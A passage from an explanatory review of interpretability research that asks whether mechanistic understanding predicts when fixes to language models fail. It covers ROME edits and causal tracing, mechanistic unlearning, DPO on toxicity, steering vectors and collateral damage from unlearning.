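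At a failure rate of 8%, 1,000 answers contain 80 failures and 920 sound answers. The alarm flags 56 of the failures, missing 24, and also flags 276 of the sound answers, so only about one flagged answer in six is a failure. If the team reviewed every flagged answer, about a third of the total, and corrected the failures it found, the failure rate would fall from 8% to 2.4%.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the team does with flagged answers. In this task every sound answer is a refusal, so the team could replace each flagged answer with a refusal without making any sound answer worse. In ordinary use, most requests wouldn't involve Harry Potter, and a false alarm could block a good answer. The experiment doesn't estimate how often that would happen.

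An alarm of this kind also does not change the fix. If researchers understood the mechanism well enough, they might build a fix that needs fewer alarms, and several groups have tested that idea directly.

### Editing a fact where the model stores it

The obvious way to use a mechanism is to find where a model stores a fact and edit the weights there. ROME edits a fact by changing one MLP's output weights, and its developers chose which layer to edit using causal tracing. Causal tracing adds random noise to the name in a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

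For a prompt about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations raised it to 0.462, they would have recovered half of the loss, a tracing effect of 0.5. The procedure resembles an interchange intervention because it copies activations between two runs. But the base is a scrambled input instead of an ordinary one, and no high-level model specifies the expected output when the source and base have different answers.

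Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly, and inserted a false answer for each with ROME at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

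Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit, some as early as layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. This made almost no difference to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, the usual choice, the average score was 99%, and the correlation between an edit's score and the tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13). Across all the layers Hase and colleagues tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

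ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for any predictor to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the gap between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on paraphrases, which is a closer test of whether a fix will hold. They also got it with a second localisation method, a second model and a second dataset.

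They then tried variants of the editing task that were closer to tracing. In one they erased the true answer instead of inserting a false one, and in another they made the model give the true answer even when noise was added to the name, as it is in tracing. Across all the variants and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The result for erasure is the most surprising, since one would expect knowing where a fact is stored to help with removing it.

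Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Another possibility, based on Makelov and colleagues' proof, is that an edit works through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. On either account, tracing shows where information is during a normal run, while a successful edit shows only that changing a location can change the answer.

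Later work has mostly strengthened this warning. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) constructs an example in which editing seems to give the strongest possible evidence for where a behaviour is located, but the location is wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that successful unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select.

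*LACUNA* also points out that the dispute has been hard to settle because nobody knows where a trained model stores a given piece of knowledge. If researchers use one attribution method to define the right place and then score another method against it, they learn only whether the methods agree. To avoid this, researchers using the *LACUNA* testbed choose which weights will hold the information before training the model on it. They can then check whether an unlearning method changed those weights, which might help to separate bad localisation from bad editing.

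### Edits that hold in a new format

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that some kinds of localisation do help. They start from an account of how a language model answers questions such as which sport an athlete plays. MLPs in certain layers look up the athlete and add the sport to the activations at the athlete's name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer in the required format.

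If this account is right, an edit that changes only the extraction step leaves the old sport in the activations, and the model may still retrieve it by another route when the question is in a different format. Editing the lookup should remove the old sport whatever the format.

To test this, Guo and colleagues edited three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters so that they would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes at a time. They fine-tuned only the components that a given method had selected, while also training the model to keep its other facts and general language ability. Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it selected components by their effect on the output. To select the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read the sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. Each method could change about the same number of weights.

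The training prompt was "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", and the new format was a multiple-choice question with four sports. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well, beating the others by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. After edits guided by output effects, probes could still read the original sport in the early layers, with accuracy peaking near 100%, as the forecast implied.

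The researchers also tested how easily the old facts came back. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Models whose edits were guided by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers.

This is some of the best evidence that a mechanism can be used to predict where a fix will fail, because it explains both why the fix failed in the new format and why the old information remained in the model. But the advantage was much smaller when Guo and colleagues edited the model to say that every athlete in one sport played golf. The retraining result comes from a single task, because in the others the facts returned too easily or not at all under every method. On CounterFact, the dataset Hase and colleagues had used, the edits to lookup layers again held best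 in multiple-choice questions.

Another possible explanation is that the lookup layers are simply good layers to edit. Hase and colleagues had found that an edit's success depends heavily on the choice of layer, even when it does not depend on where the fact is stored. Guo and colleagues compared their edits with edits to randomly chosen MLPs, which makes this explanation less likely. A comparison with edits to other equally sized blocks of neighbouring layers would be a stronger control.

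The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing each fact separately shows which layer to edit for that fact, and the model still had to complete a sentence in their paraphrase tests. Guo and colleagues chose one group of layers by its function and tested the edits in a format that could bypass the edited step. Knowing the mechanism may do little to make an edit work on the original prompt and still show which new formats will make the edit fail.

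Neither group used DAS or checked a high-level causal model with interchange interventions. For the CounterFact facts, Guo and colleagues used path patching, which corrupts a single connection between two components and measures the effect. They first found the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that feed those components. Path patching is a causal method, but it measures how much a connection matters and doesn't test what value the connection carries.

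Knowing where information remains after unlearning doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. According to Guo and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2024) measured the traces that unlearning had left inside models and targeted the MLPs containing them, but found no practical method that removed the traces.

### Training that leaves the old mechanism in place

Researchers who fine-tune a whole model don't choose where to edit it, so they have to find out afterwards what the training changed. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this for toxic language in GPT2-medium. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred continuations more likely and rejected ones less likely. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

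To find where toxicity came from, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, and it was 94% accurate. Each hidden unit in an MLP adds its own vector to the residual stream when it is active, so they looked for the vectors closest to the classifier's direction. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, which suggests that its direction influences the output.

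DPO barely changed the toxic vectors or any of the model's other weights, and each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which kept it away from the states that activate the toxic vectors. When the researchers altered the weights to make seven of these vectors easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458. Lee and colleagues describe the training as bypassing the old capability without removing it.

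If that is right, the fix should fail on any input that moves the residual stream back towards those states. A team would want this kind of forecast before release, but Lee and colleagues tested it by changing the weights, not the prompts. They ask whether someone could measure, without relying on test samples, how easily a model's training can be undone, and leave this for future work.

The toxic vectors also explain only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took several models before DPO and set the activations of their toxic neurons to the values they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction. Even 24% of the drop from 0.453 to 0.208 would lower the score only to about 0.39.

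Both results can be true. Strengthening a few vectors may be enough to bring toxicity back even if training reduced it mainly by other means. A monitor that tracked only the toxic neurons would detect them becoming active again, but it would miss failures in whatever produced the other 76% or more of the reduction.

Lee and colleagues used a classifier, a comparison of vectors, and subtraction. The method in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* is closer to an interchange intervention, except that it copies values between two versions of a model instead of between two inputs. It measures how much a set of neurons contributes to the fix, but doesn't test a high-level causal model of how the fixed model produces its output.

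### Steering vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

A steering vector is a fix that someone adds to a model's activations while it runs, leaving the weights alone. A common recipe uses pairs of answers, where one shows a trait (such as honesty) and the other does not. With $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ for the activations at the same place in the $i$-th pair, the steering vector is the average difference:

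$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right).$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ during a run should make the trait stronger, and subtracting it should make it weaker. Unlike a swap, this shifts every input by the same amount, whatever value the trait already had.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested the recipe on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They applied each vector at seven strengths and used a logit difference to measure how strongly the model preferred the answer with the trait. The vector's steerability is the slope of a line fitted to these seven results. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength adds 2 to the logit difference, and a negative slope means the vector reduces the model's preference for the answer with the trait.

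For several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. An average can hide this. If 60% of inputs have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, and the vector appears to work. Part of the variation came from irrelevant features. Some vectors worked better when the answer with the trait was option A, and others when it was option B, although the researchers had balanced the options when they built the vectors.

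Tan and colleagues shifted the inputs by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked well on the altered ones, with rank correlations across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steerability on the original prompts was also correlated between the two models (0.77), so the trait seems to matter more than the model.

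Any method based on mechanisms should have to predict better than these correlations do. A team can test a vector on ordinary prompts and get a fair idea of how it will rank against other vectors after a shift, without knowing why it works. But the correlations don't identify the inputs on which a good vector will fail. Tan and colleagues also found weak evidence that steering carries over less well when the unsteered model behaves differently in the two settings. That is a concern for safety fixes, which are often meant to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't normally show.

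*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) predicts some of this from the activations by measuring how closely the individual differences align with their average. If two pairs of answers give the differences (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.9, 0.3), and each difference has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with it. If the second difference is (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the average is (0.1, 0.3) and the similarities fall to about 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well.

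Steering was more reliable when the activation differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed clearly separate clusters. A team can calculate both measures before steering, which could help it reject a poor vector early. The measures describe the activations but don't test a causal mechanism, so they are like the attention patterns in the bracket networks, which predicted behaviour without necessarily producing it.

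Some researchers train a direction instead of using an average difference, which brings back the risk of a subspace that works through an abnormal pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effects of swapping along a direction and swapping the model's whole state at the same place. Swapping along an average difference has roughly the same effect as swapping the whole state, but a direction trained for a larger effect can exceed it. When it does, some of the effect probably comes from how the researchers trained the direction.

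Passing this check doesn't validate a fix. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that removing a behaviour with a direction shows only that the behaviour can be changed. Even if the direction has no excess effect, other parts of the model may still be able to produce the same behaviour.

### Damage outside the target

A fix can also fail by changing behaviour it should have left alone. Researchers seem to have had more success predicting this kind of failure from a model's internals, but so far they have used structural measures rather than verified causal variables.

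*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varies only the model. Unlearning did less damage to other knowledge in models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from it, and this held for three unlearning algorithms. In principle, a team could measure the overlap before unlearning and expect more damage where it is large. But low overlap doesn't show that the model won't produce the unlearned knowledge when someone asks for it differently.

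*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studies edits to individual units in networks trained to be easier to read. Edits stayed confined when they targeted units that were active on few inputs and switched on and off cleanly. Units whose output corresponded to a recognisable word were, if anything, worse places to edit (a rank correlation of 0.48 in the wrong direction). A unit with an obvious meaning can still be active in many contexts, so its label is a poor guide to what else an edit will affect.

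### A fix verified by swaps and then tested on shifted inputs

No published study except the one on the Harry Potter task seems to use interchange interventions to confirm how a fix works and then test the fix on shifted inputs. Even there, the fix was an instruction in the prompt, and Huang and colleagues predicted each answer's outcome after the model had processed the request. They didn't use the refusal variable to predict in advance that adding "Book: " would cause more failures than a longer passage.

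The sports edits would be a good test case. Before editing a model to output "baseball" as a certain basketball player's sport, a team could use DAS to find where the model stores an athlete's sport, and confirm the location by swapping the stored value between athletes who play different sports. After the edit, the team would run the edited model on the player's name, copy the sport variable from that run into the original model's run on a footballer, and check which sport the original model outputs.

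If the answer is "baseball", the edit has changed the stored sport and should hold in other formats. If the answer is "basketball", the old sport is still stored and the edit probably changes only the extraction step, so the team would predict that the old sport will return in a multiple-choice question. Because this test uses only the original prompt format, the team could record a prediction for every edited athlete before asking any multiple-choice questions.

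The swap would have to work between two versions of a model. This is plausible if the edit leaves most of the weights unchanged, but the team should check it on athletes whose sport the edit didn't change. The prediction could also be wrong if the model retrieves the sport from somewhere else when it answers a multiple-choice question. The team could count how often this happens across 64 edited athletes and several ways of choosing which weights to edit. Guo and colleagues have shown that some of these edits carry over to multiple-choice questions and many do not, so a method that always predicted success would often be wrong.
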